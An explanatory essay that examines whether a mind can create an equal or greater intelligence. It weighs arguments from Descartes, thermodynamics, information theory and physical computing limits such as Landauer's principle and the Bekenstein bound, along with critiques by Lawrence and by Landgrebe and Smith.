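# Can a system create an intelligence equal to or greater than its own? The arguments from thermodynamics and information theory

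## What exactly is claimed when people say that nothing can create its intellectual equal or superior?

Philosophers have long asked whether a system can create an intelligence equal to or greater than its own, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers still debate it. People who answer no usually reason from some quantity that they say never grows, such as the order in a sealed vessel of gas, the information in a message passed from person to person, or the complexity of what a computer program can print. People who answer yes point to children who outdo their parents, to natural selection, which produced minds without having one, and to machines that beat their makers at chess. The boldest version of this view is the "intelligence explosion" thesis of the mathematician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens by summarizing it as the claim that a sufficiently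 advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build an even smarter one, and so on until the machines vastly exceeded human intelligence.

"Nothing can create its equal or superior" covers more than one claim, because "create" and "intelligence" each have several meanings. This makes the dispute hard to settle in general terms.

### Three claims

The *strict claim* is that a system can create only intelligences lower than its own. The *equality claim* is that a system can create at best an intelligence equal to its own. The *ceiling claim* is that there is a finite limit that no intelligence can exceed, whatever creates it.

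Suppose every mind's intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The strict claim is that a mind can create only lesser minds, and the equality claim is that it can create nothing greater than its equal. The strict claim implies the equality claim, but the reverse does not hold. If minds could copy themselves perfectly and create nothing else, the equality claim would be true and the strict claim false. A single perfect copy would therefore refute only the strict claim, while a single superior creation would refute both.

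The ceiling claim is independent of the other two. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes a process in which each agent builds a more intelligent successor until some limit stops it. If a mind at level 50 builds one at level 60, and so on up to level 1,000, where the process ends, that world has a ceiling even though nearly every creator in it has built a mind more intelligent than itself. A different world could have an uncreated mind at every level from 1 upward, without end, each able to build only less intelligent minds. The strict claim is true in that world, which has no ceiling. If those minds could also copy themselves perfectly, the equality claim would hold, still without a ceiling.

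People often confuse the claim that intelligence has an absolute limit with the claim that machines cannot surpass human beings. Maciej, in *Technological Singularity*, argues that an ever-increasing machine intelligence is impossible "because of an absolute limit on intelligence". That conclusion follows if the limit exists. Concluding that machines cannot surpass human beings would also require the limit to be at or near the human level.

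### Descartes and Kelly

The intuition behind the strict and equality claims is much older than computers. René Descartes relied on a version of it in the Third Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). In Jonathan Bennett's 2004 English version, the "total cause" of a thing "must contain at least as much reality as does the effect". Descartes reasoned that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and that a cause cannot give what it does not have. For example, only something that contains everything found in a stone, "either straightforwardly or in some higher form", can produce a stone, and only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can warm a cold object. He argued from this principle that his idea of a perfect God must have come from God, since no lesser cause would have been adequate.

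Descartes's principle is an ancestor of the claim that nothing can create its intellectual superior. It does not support the stricter claim that nothing can create its equal, because it requires only that a cause have "at least as much" reality as its effect. Descartes also recognizes very few grades of reality. A quality has less than a finite substance, which has less than an infinite one. A quick human mind and a slow one are both finite substances, so they have the same grade. Descartes does count knowledge among the perfections, and a reader may extend the principle to degrees of intelligence on that basis, but doing so needs a further argument.

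The most important word in the principle is "total". Descartes considered whether his parents might have caused him, and answered that they had only arranged matter and had not made him as a thinking thing. When critics objected that flies and plants seem to come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life, he replied that if animals do have some perfection that lifeless things lack, then sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause. This defense rules out any counterexample, because a creation that exceeds its apparent creator is taken as evidence of a further cause. But it also means that the principle no longer limits what a particular creator can make when other causes also contribute.

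In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published on his website, The Technium, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "up-creation" for making something that exceeds its maker. Puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce, and he thinks such cases have led people to feel that a creation must be less than its creator. Kelly does not accept this as a general law, since schoolchildren carry calculators far better at arithmetic than they will ever be, and four billion years of evolution have produced great things from small ones. But he doubts that minds can make better minds. A frog clearly cannot, a chimpanzee probably cannot, and he sees no proof that humans can. He calls the evidence "negative and bleak", but his assessment is old. The latest success he considers is the defeat of Garry Kasparov by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, which he discounts because Kasparov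 was rattled by his belief that a human had chosen one of the moves.

*The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, another of Kelly's essays, says that the success of AI depends on whether we are smart enough to make something smarter than ourselves. This implies a threshold of intelligence below which creators fail and above which they may succeed without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann raised the same kind of threshold for machines that build machines. Kelly's claim could be true even if all three claims above are false. Elsewhere on The Technium, he also uses "upcreation" for cases where parts organise themselves into a larger whole, as honey bees form a hive. In that usage the creator is not separate from the creation, so there are not two intelligences to compare.

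### What "create" can mean

Suppose someone wants to create a chess player. The easiest way is to duplicate the file of an existing program. The copy contains only what was in the original, and the person copying the program need not understand any of it.

A programmer may instead design the player part by part, writing each rule and knowing what it is for. This requires the most understanding from the creator, but even a programmer who knows every rule may not foresee what the rules will do together forty moves into a game.

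To train a player, the programmer writes a learning procedure and supplies it with games, which other people may have played. What the player learns depends on those games. The programmer can also use *selection*, which means producing many candidates and keeping those that pass a test. Here, a machine produces many players, matches them against one another and keeps the winners. The test is called the *verifier*, and in this case it consists of the rules of chess and the results of the matches. The creator has to supply a way of recognising a better player, which is different from being one.

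Lastly, two people may have and raise a child who plays chess. The child inherits genes from both and then spends years with teachers, books and opponents that neither parent made. Whether this refutes the strict claim depends on how much of the child's skill one credits to the parents.

### What "intelligence" can mean

"Intelligence" can mean stored knowledge. This meaning is the easiest to measure but the furthest from ordinary usage, since a printed encyclopaedia holds a great deal of knowledge and cannot use it.

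Another is performance over many tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By then they had examined more than 70 other definitions, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts. Their formal measure works as follows. Place the agent in an environment that sends it observations and rewards, with the total reward never more than 1, and work out how much reward it can expect to collect. Do this for every such environment that a computer program can describe. Then add up the results, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

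Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, V is the expected total reward and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

No computer can calculate this score exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a practical test. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. If intelligence means this score, the ceiling claim is true by definition, without any appeal to physics. But that doesn't show whether an agent far below the ceiling can build an agent that scores higher than itself.

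Intelligence can also mean speed, as when one person solves the same puzzles as another in half the time. Some definitions refer to physical efficiency. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Thermodynamics applies directly to intelligence in that sense, but much less directly to knowledge or task performance.

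### The same argument under different meanings

The argument that a copy contains nothing the original lacks, and so cannot be more intelligent, is valid if "create" means copy and "intelligence" means stored knowledge. If "intelligence" means speed, the argument fails, because an identical copy running on a machine ten times as fast will answer sooner than the original and beat it in a game against the clock. If "create" means train, the argument fails even for stored knowledge, because its premise is no longer true. The new system may have read books that its maker has not.

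What counts as a counterexample also depends on the meaning. Deep Blue played better chess than its programmers, which is why Kelly uses it as a test case. Yet Legg and Hutter give it a very low score on their measure, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is therefore a counterexample to the equality claim if the claim is about every single skill, but not if it is about general performance.

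More formal work defines its terms first, so its conclusions are narrow. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Samuel Allen Alexander asks whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's) can create a more intelligent one, and answers "Not without outside help". His answer holds under idealised assumptions and for one theoretical type of intelligence. An earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), makes a similar argument, in which "create" means to design a machine while knowing its full code and knowing that the mathematics it asserts is true. That argument doesn't cover two designers who each keep part of the code secret from the other.

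### Entropy, information and complexity

The arguments from physics and information theory depend on a few technical quantities. One is *entropy*, which in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. If a box holds four coins and its visible state is the number of heads, "four heads" fits one arrangement and "two heads" fits six, so "two heads" has the higher entropy. Shaking a box that starts with four heads will probably move it to a state with higher entropy.

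In information theory, entropy is the average uncertainty of a source in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, so its entropy is about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits you learn, on average, about one variable by knowing another. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and calls out the result to you. If she is always right, her call carries 1 bit about the coin. It also carries 1 bit if she always calls the opposite, once you know her habit. If she is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if she calls without looking, it carries zero.

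*Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program runs. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. High complexity in this sense therefore doesn't indicate intelligence, or even meaning.

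Theorems about these quantities hold only for systems cut off from their surroundings in some respect. An *isolated system*, such as a perfectly sealed and insulated flask, exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. An *informationally closed system* receives no data or random input from outside after it starts. An isolated system is always informationally closed, because a signal needs energy or matter to carry it, but an informationally closed system need not be isolated. For example, a computer that plays chess against itself from a fixed program, with no network connection, is informationally closed but still draws electricity and gives off heat. A child at school is neither isolated nor informationally closed. Catholic Insight's *Entropic AI*, a popular version of the argument from entropy, lists "a living organism" among its closed systems, although an organism must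 take in food and give off heat to survive.

### The general form of the arguments

Nearly all the arguments for the strict and equality claims have the same structure:

1. Some quantity Q cannot increase from creator to creation.
2. Intelligence requires Q.
3. So intelligence cannot increase from creator to creation.

For Descartes, Q is reality or perfection. In the popular argument from thermodynamics, it is order, the opposite of entropy. In arguments from copying, it is mutual information, and in arguments about programs, it is Kolmogorov complexity. A newer candidate comes from *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint and not an established result. It argues that a finite formal system can check a certain truth about its own limits when someone supplies it, but cannot originate that truth.

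The conclusion follows only if "requires" in the second premise means that any gain in intelligence takes a gain in Q. It does not follow if each level of intelligence merely needs some minimum amount of Q. A creator with 100 units of Q might work at a level that needs only 40, and pass on 80 units to a creation that works at a level needing all 80. The creation would then be more intelligent than its creator despite having less Q. The weaker premise does support a limit, but the creator's stock of Q sets that limit, which may lie well above the creator's own intelligence. The strict claim also needs Q to fall at every act of creation.

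Such an argument can therefore fail at two points. One is the premise that Q cannot increase. A theorem may establish this for isolated or informationally closed systems, but the creator in question eats, reads, runs experiments or lets its creation do so. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, in *What is an intelligent machine?*, held that brains and computers alike can select appropriately at a rate better than chance only because of information they have received and processed. If he was right, intelligence depends on information, but his claim doesn't limit that information to what the creator already had.

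The link between Q and intelligence may also be weaker than the argument needs, or absent. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is low for a program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. Such a program would fit on a few pages, though no existing computer could finish running it. A complete record of a bad player's games may have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, because it may have no description nearly as short.

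## Does the second law of thermodynamics forbid it?

People who think nature stops a mind from making a better one usually appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. According to this law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. The law is statistical. All the air in a room could gather in one corner for a moment, but the odds against it are so great that nobody will ever see it happen.

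The second law says that the total entropy of an isolated system cannot decrease, so one part of the system can lose entropy as long as the rest gains at least as much. For example, when a kilogram of water at 0 °C freezes in air at −10 °C, it gives off about 334,000 joules of heat. The change in entropy is the heat divided by the absolute temperature at which it leaves or arrives, so the water loses about 1,220 joules per kelvin and the colder air gains about 1,270. Total entropy rises even though the ice is more orderly than the water was.

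### The argument from order

The popular argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Order cannot arise from less order.
2. Intelligence is a form of order.
3. So a creation is at best as ordered as its creator, and at best as intelligent.

If the argument worked, it would establish the equality claim. Catholic Insight, which applies the second law to AI, makes an exception for "a being – or Being – who puts order and specificity back into things". But a human programmer is a being, so the exception covers the case in dispute. People use the same reasoning against evolution. WHYY's *Orange cat takes on creationist argument regarding thermodynamics* quotes a reader willing to bet that nobody could plausibly defend evolution in light of the second law.

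The freezing water shows that order can arise from less order, provided that heat can escape. Creators also take in energy and give off heat, whether they are engineers eating food, factories burning fuel or data centres drawing electricity. The Earth as a whole isn't isolated either. It receives sunlight from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin and radiates the same amount of energy back to space at about 255 kelvin, so it sends out over twenty times as much entropy as it receives. This net export of entropy allows living things and their machines to become more orderly.

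The inventor Ray Kurzweil said at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that all of life and technology is insignificant beside the entropy of the environment. If intelligence ever uses up what the environment offers, he said, that point lies far beyond anything we can now conceive. He is right about the scale. But he treats the growing chaos as the resource, whereas organisms and machines use concentrated energy, which becomes scarcer as entropy grows.

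The argument fails even if the creator is isolated. A sealed workshop might contain an engineer, a charged battery and a heap of parts. The second law requires that the workshop's total entropy not fall between morning and evening, but it doesn't restrict how the machine's entropy compares with the engineer's. The machine may end up more orderly than the engineer by any measure, as long as the battery runs down and the room warms up enough to compensate.

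### Low entropy and intelligence

The premise that intelligence is order also fails if "order" means low entropy, which is the only kind of order the second law covers. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, but it has no intelligence. Freezing a brain lowers its entropy and stops it from thinking.

What a brain knows has very little effect on its thermodynamic entropy. If a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, they correspond to about 10⁻⁸ joules per kelvin. Warming a 1.4-kilogram brain by less than a billionth of a degree changes its entropy by the same amount, so a slight fever has a far larger effect than a lifetime of study.

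Some researchers define intelligence in thermodynamic terms, but they don't equate it with low entropy. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) describes a proposal by Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, who modelled intelligent behaviour with a force that maximises "causal path entropy", which measures how many arrangements a system could pass through on its way to possible futures. Roughly, such a system keeps its options open. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence as making valid but otherwise rare outcomes likelier. In chess, for example, random moves seldom lead to a quick checkmate, but a strong player makes one much more probable. Neither definition is generally accepted, but under both, intelligence depends on how a system affects its future, so a cold crystal would have very little despite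 its low entropy.

### What information costs

Thermodynamics does constrain minds, because handling information takes energy. According to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules.

A memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

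Landauer's principle became a standard answer to a puzzle James Clerk Maxwell posed a century earlier. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two halves of a container of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One half heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

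A simple mechanism can't do the job of Maxwell's demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes Marian Smoluchowski's analysis of a trapdoor on a spring that opens in only one direction. Collisions with the gas heat the trapdoor to the gas's temperature, after which it jiggles open at random and lets molecules through both ways. The trapdoor may seem to violate the second law for a short time, but not in the long run.

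The demon seems harder to defeat, because it observes the molecules and then acts. In the 1920s Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing a single molecule:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which side the molecule is on.
2. It lets the molecule push the partition to the far end, like a piston. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings and does up to kT ln 2 of work.
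3. The box is back where it started, but the demon still has a record of one bit. To repeat the cycle indefinitely with a finite memory, it must erase that record, at a cost of at least kT ln 2.

Even at best, Szilard's demon gains no net work. The same is true of any feedback controller, a device that measures something and acts on the result. Over a complete cycle at temperature T, its measurements let it extract at most kT times the mutual information between the measurements and the system, or kT ln 2 of work per bit. If the demon misjudges which side the molecule is on one time in ten, each measurement carries only about 0.53 bits, so at room temperature it can extract at most about 1.5×10⁻²¹ joules per cycle.

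This limit doesn't depend on the controller's designer. A better measurement raises the maximum gain, even if the designer could never have made that measurement unaided.

A controller can also benefit from a pattern it knows beforehand. *A coding theoretic study of homogeneous Markovian predictive games* (2025) turns Szilard's engine into a game in which a scientist chooses the settings before learning where the molecule is. The scientist has a strategy that gains work without limit unless the molecule's positions settle into one particular long-run proportion. *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016) notes that an engine can turn predictable information into useful work only if someone knows the information in advance, and that the process uses up the information.

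Philosophers disagree about whether information explains the demon's failure. On his page *Maxwell's Demon*, John Norton recalls a study with John Earman that found the usual account either circular or unsupported. Their criticism doesn't repair the argument from order. If Landauer's principle holds only because it presupposes the second law, anyone who appeals to that law must also accept the principle. If the principle lacks good support, the minimum energy dissipated by erasing a bit is uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't show that a system can't create an intelligence equal to or greater than its own.

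### The entropy account of a growing brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over the 20 years it takes to grow an intelligent adult, it gives off about 1.3×10¹⁰ joules of heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, carrying away one bit of entropy takes kT ln 2 of heat, or just under 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's heat therefore carries away entropy equivalent to roughly 4×10³⁰ bits.

Edge's *Communal Intelligence* estimates that the brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one stores a single bit, the brain exports about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits of entropy for every bit it stores. At Landauer's minimum, overwriting every synapse once would take about three millionths of a joule, which a 20-watt brain uses in less than a millionth of a second.

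The synapses are only part of the order in a brain, since the body also has to build the cells. For an estimate of the total that is deliberately far too high, we can treat the brain as 1.4 kilograms of water and suppose that growing it meant removing all of its entropy, as if the result were a perfect crystal at absolute zero. That would be a reduction of about 6×10²⁶ bits, and the entropy exported as heat would still be about seven thousand times as large.

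The second law sets a minimum for the energy that intelligence requires, and that minimum does not depend on how intelligent the creator is. If a child grows up to be more intelligent than both parents, the extra ability must still come from somewhere, but thermodynamics requires only that the child get enough food and that the heat escape. How close a brain comes to the minimum is a separate research question. Frankel (2022), in *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence*, interviewed the physicist David Wolpert, whose calculations of the energy needed to acquire and process information could help answer it.

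### Lawrence's comparison with perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, uses thermodynamics more carefully than the popular argument does. In a blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines every major carmaker of 1925 spending heavily on a race to build the first car that needs no fuel. He calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly", and clarifies in a footnote that he means a "superintelligence singularity".

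*The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind the comparison. It describes an abstract system that nobody outside can observe. Each variable in the system has its own entropy, and the sum of these entropies stays constant. For example, if two fair coins always land the same way, each has 1 bit of entropy, so the sum is 2 bits. Their joint entropy is only 1 bit, because seeing one coin tells you how the other landed. The difference between the sum and the joint entropy, 1 bit, measures their correlation. If the coins gradually become independent, the joint entropy rises to 2 bits and the correlation falls to zero, but the sum of their individual entropies is still 2 bits. Lawrence has the system move from correlation towards disorder as fast as this constraint allows.

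He derives a version of Landauer's principle from these rules under further conditions, including a very large number of variables. He acknowledges gaps, including that he assumes without proof that the probabilities belong to a particular mathematical family. The paper makes no argument about superintelligence.

In *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, a memorial talk for the physicist David MacKay, Lawrence (2026) argues that a system trying to improve itself must learn from its environment, store what it learns, process it and erase old memories to make room. Each step uses resources or has a limit, so he concludes that no system can improve itself without end. He says that unlimited self-improvement "violates conservation of information".

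Much of this is right, but it supports only the ceiling claim, not the other two. Lawrence's constraints would allow a machine to design a successor a thousand times as capable before reaching a limit. Heat engines have a similar history. Early steam engines turned less than 1 per cent of their fuel's energy into work, and the best modern gas-fired power stations manage more than 60 per cent. Thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for such engines, but people still used the power of inefficient engines to build better ones.

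Lawrence's figures suggest that computation could be far more energy-efficient than it is in brains or modern computers. He takes 10¹⁵ operations a second as a conservative estimate for a brain and assumes that each operation erases one bit. At Landauer's minimum, a year of this would take about 100 joules. A real brain uses about 6×10⁸ joules a year, millions of times as much, and he estimates that modern computers use billions of times the minimum. These figures don't address the absolute limits on computation, but they give no reason to place a limit at the human level.

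The appeal to conservation of information is weaker. Information is conserved in the inaccessible game because the game is isolated, so no information can enter or leave. But the first step in Lawrence's account of self-improvement is to extract information from the environment. The game's conservation rule therefore doesn't apply to a machine that reads, measures and runs experiments.

He also appeals to Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity and so limits how precisely anyone can estimate it. This limit loosens as data accumulate. With a hundred times as many independent observations, the smallest achievable error typically falls to a tenth of its earlier size. A learner who collects more observations than its teacher can therefore make a better estimate.

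In a later set of slides, *Information and Intelligence*, Lawrence (2026) poses the comparison as a question: "Same fundamental impossibility?" The question form describes the state of the argument more fairly.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different argument that doesn't depend on entropy increasing. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that neither hand-written models nor machine learning could master human dialogue in full generality. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they drew on thermodynamics and mathematics to argue that people could not produce machine intelligence, either by designing it or by setting up an environment in which it might evolve.

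Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and answer objections. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. They conclude that no computer will have general intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.

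The central technical idea in the argument is *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as taking all possible cases together. The argument uses an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If every player starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence.

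A machine learning system's good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later data will always differ and the guarantee will never apply.

A model can still succeed without a guarantee, however. People also learn without one, from a past that differs from their future. A non-ergodic process can also be modeled, since one line of arithmetic describes the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Their argument therefore also requires that real systems lack recurring patterns a model could use. But they accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax, so at least some of those patterns exist.

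They are also strict materialists, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Their view therefore implies that at least one physical system, the brain, copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They need to explain why a machine couldn't do the same.

A familiar objection to their view is that a brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They answer that nobody could find the equations and measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one against training or selection, which don't start from a description of a brain. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't forecast an open environment. But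 a person's life is also one course of events, and a machine would be just as intelligent as the person if it responded to everything as the person would have.

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), an earlier reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can partly emulate a mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. A partial emulation can still outdo the original at particular tasks, as Deep Blue did at chess. Whether machines can achieve the full generality of human intelligence remains in dispute. Landgrebe and Smith's case against it rests partly on a prediction that no learning system will stay reliable as its environment keeps changing. They cite flawed and contaminated benchmarks as a reason to doubt reports of progress, but they accept that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

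If their argument succeeded, it would rule out general intelligence in any machine, even one much less intelligent than its maker. But it wouldn't support the strict or equality claim for creators in general, because two parents can raise a child more intelligent than themselves without a mathematical model of the child's brain.

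## What ceilings does physics place on any intelligence, whoever builds it?

Brains and computers are physical objects that store, change and move information. Physics limits how much of this an object of a given size and energy can do, and these limits are the best evidence for the ceiling claim.

### Speed, memory and distance

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a system must move between two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. Physicists call such states *orthogonal*. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the move takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant (about 6.6×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. The proof has four steps:

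1. A quantum state is a sum of components, each of which has a definite energy and oscillates at a frequency proportional to that energy.
2. The overlap S between the state at time t and the starting state begins at 1. It reaches 0 when the two states are orthogonal.
3. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each component and averaging gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S, where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S.
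4. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Earlier limits on a system's speed depended on the spread of its energy rather than the average. A system can have a small average energy and a huge spread, so those limits set no maximum speed for a given supply of energy.

A computer has to pass through a long series of different states, which it can do at a rate of at most 2E/h, half the maximum rate for alternating between two states. One extra joule therefore adds at most about 3×10³³ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total maximum rate. The theorem still stands, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly.

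In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of mc²/h bits a second for a computer of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits a second. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids that problem and allows up to four times Bremermann's figure for the same mass.

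Physics also limits memory. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a 1.4-kilogram brain with a radius of 7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.5×10⁴² bits, while its synapses might store about 10¹⁵. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein explains that the idea came from a thought experiment in which someone lowers an object to the edge of a black hole and drops it in, adding as little energy as possible. The object's entropy can no longer be seen from outside, and the black hole's own entropy grows only slightly, so total entropy would seem to fall unless the object's entropy had a limit.

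Physicists still discuss what this formula covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes counterexamples that depend on how one defines E and R. For instance, quantum effects can make the energy of a confined field negative, which would make the limit negative too, but no system can hold fewer than zero bits. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), physicists widely accept a version by Casini as proven, but it needs a further assumption to match Bekenstein's original formula.

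The limit on memory also depends on a limit on space. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) points out that a fixed amount of energy can store any amount of information if the box holding it has no size limit.

However, a larger mind takes longer to send signals from one side to the other. Nothing can cross an object of radius R in less than 2R/c. Light would cross a human brain in about half a nanosecond, but a nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second, roughly the speed of the fastest fibres, takes about 1.4 milliseconds. A machine with light-speed signals would have the same delay if it were 420 kilometres across.

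### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits to calculate the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy (mc², about 9×10¹⁶ joules) went into computing, it could perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. He estimated its memory from the entropy of a litre of radiation with that much energy, which gave about 2×10³¹ bits.

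Nobody knows how to build such a machine. All its matter would have to become radiation at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require the computer to take in and give off about 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits.

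His estimate for ordinary matter is lower. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum for the one-litre computer by a factor of a thousand if it works in parallel and a billion if it works one step at a time. For ordinary matter, the same argument leaves the parallel limit at 10⁴⁰ and lowers the step-by-step limit to 10³⁹.

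Lloyd put the gap between the computers of 2000 and his one-kilogram machine at 40 orders of magnitude, in a passage Clark (2000) quoted on a mailing list. Closing that gap would take 250 years even if computers kept improving at their historical exponential rate, which Lloyd thought highly unlikely.

### From limited computers to a limit on intelligence

A limit on memory implies a limit on intelligence, at least for minds of limited size and energy. An object that can hold at most N bits has at most 2^N distinguishable states, and the laws of physics determine how each state responds to what happens to it. So a region of given size and energy can contain only a finite number of distinguishable minds. On any scale of intelligence, at least one of these minds has the highest score.

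These formulas set a final ceiling only if a mind cannot keep gaining space and energy forever. *Computational capacity of the universe* applies them to all the matter in the universe and gets finite totals, even for a single computer made of all that matter.

The formulas for these limits contain the energy, mass and size of the finished system, along with constants of nature, but no term for its creator. If a brilliant engineer and a blind search program produced identical computers, both would have the same maximum speed and memory.

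These limits would stop a creator from building something more intelligent than itself only if the creator had already reached the ceiling. Even a creator at the ceiling for its own size could build something larger. A 100-megawatt data centre, for example, uses five million times as much power as a human brain.

### How far brains and chips are from Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat for erasing a bit, which gives one way to measure how much more energy-efficient computation could become. On Lawrence's assumption of 10¹⁵ one-bit erasures a second, a 20-watt brain uses about seven million times the minimum. That multiple would fall to about 700,000 if each operation erased ten bits, or rise to about 70 million if the brain performed only a tenth as many one-bit operations.

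Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, assume that computer chips perform 2.5×10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, a chip uses about 1.4 billion times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If each erases 16 bits, it uses about 90 million times the minimum. A chip ten times as efficient would still use at least about nine million times the minimum in either case.

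These figures don't show whether chips or brains are more efficient, because an arithmetic operation on a chip isn't equivalent to an operation in a brain. Landauer's limit applies only to steps that erase information. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so have no minimum heat output.

### Why brains don't simply grow larger

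Brains run into practical limits long before they reach these ceilings. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that in most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so they sit further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals. Longer axons mean longer delays unless the axons also get thicker. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. The human brain already uses 20 per cent of the body's resting energy but makes up 2 per cent of its weight.

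Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by 60 per cent. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

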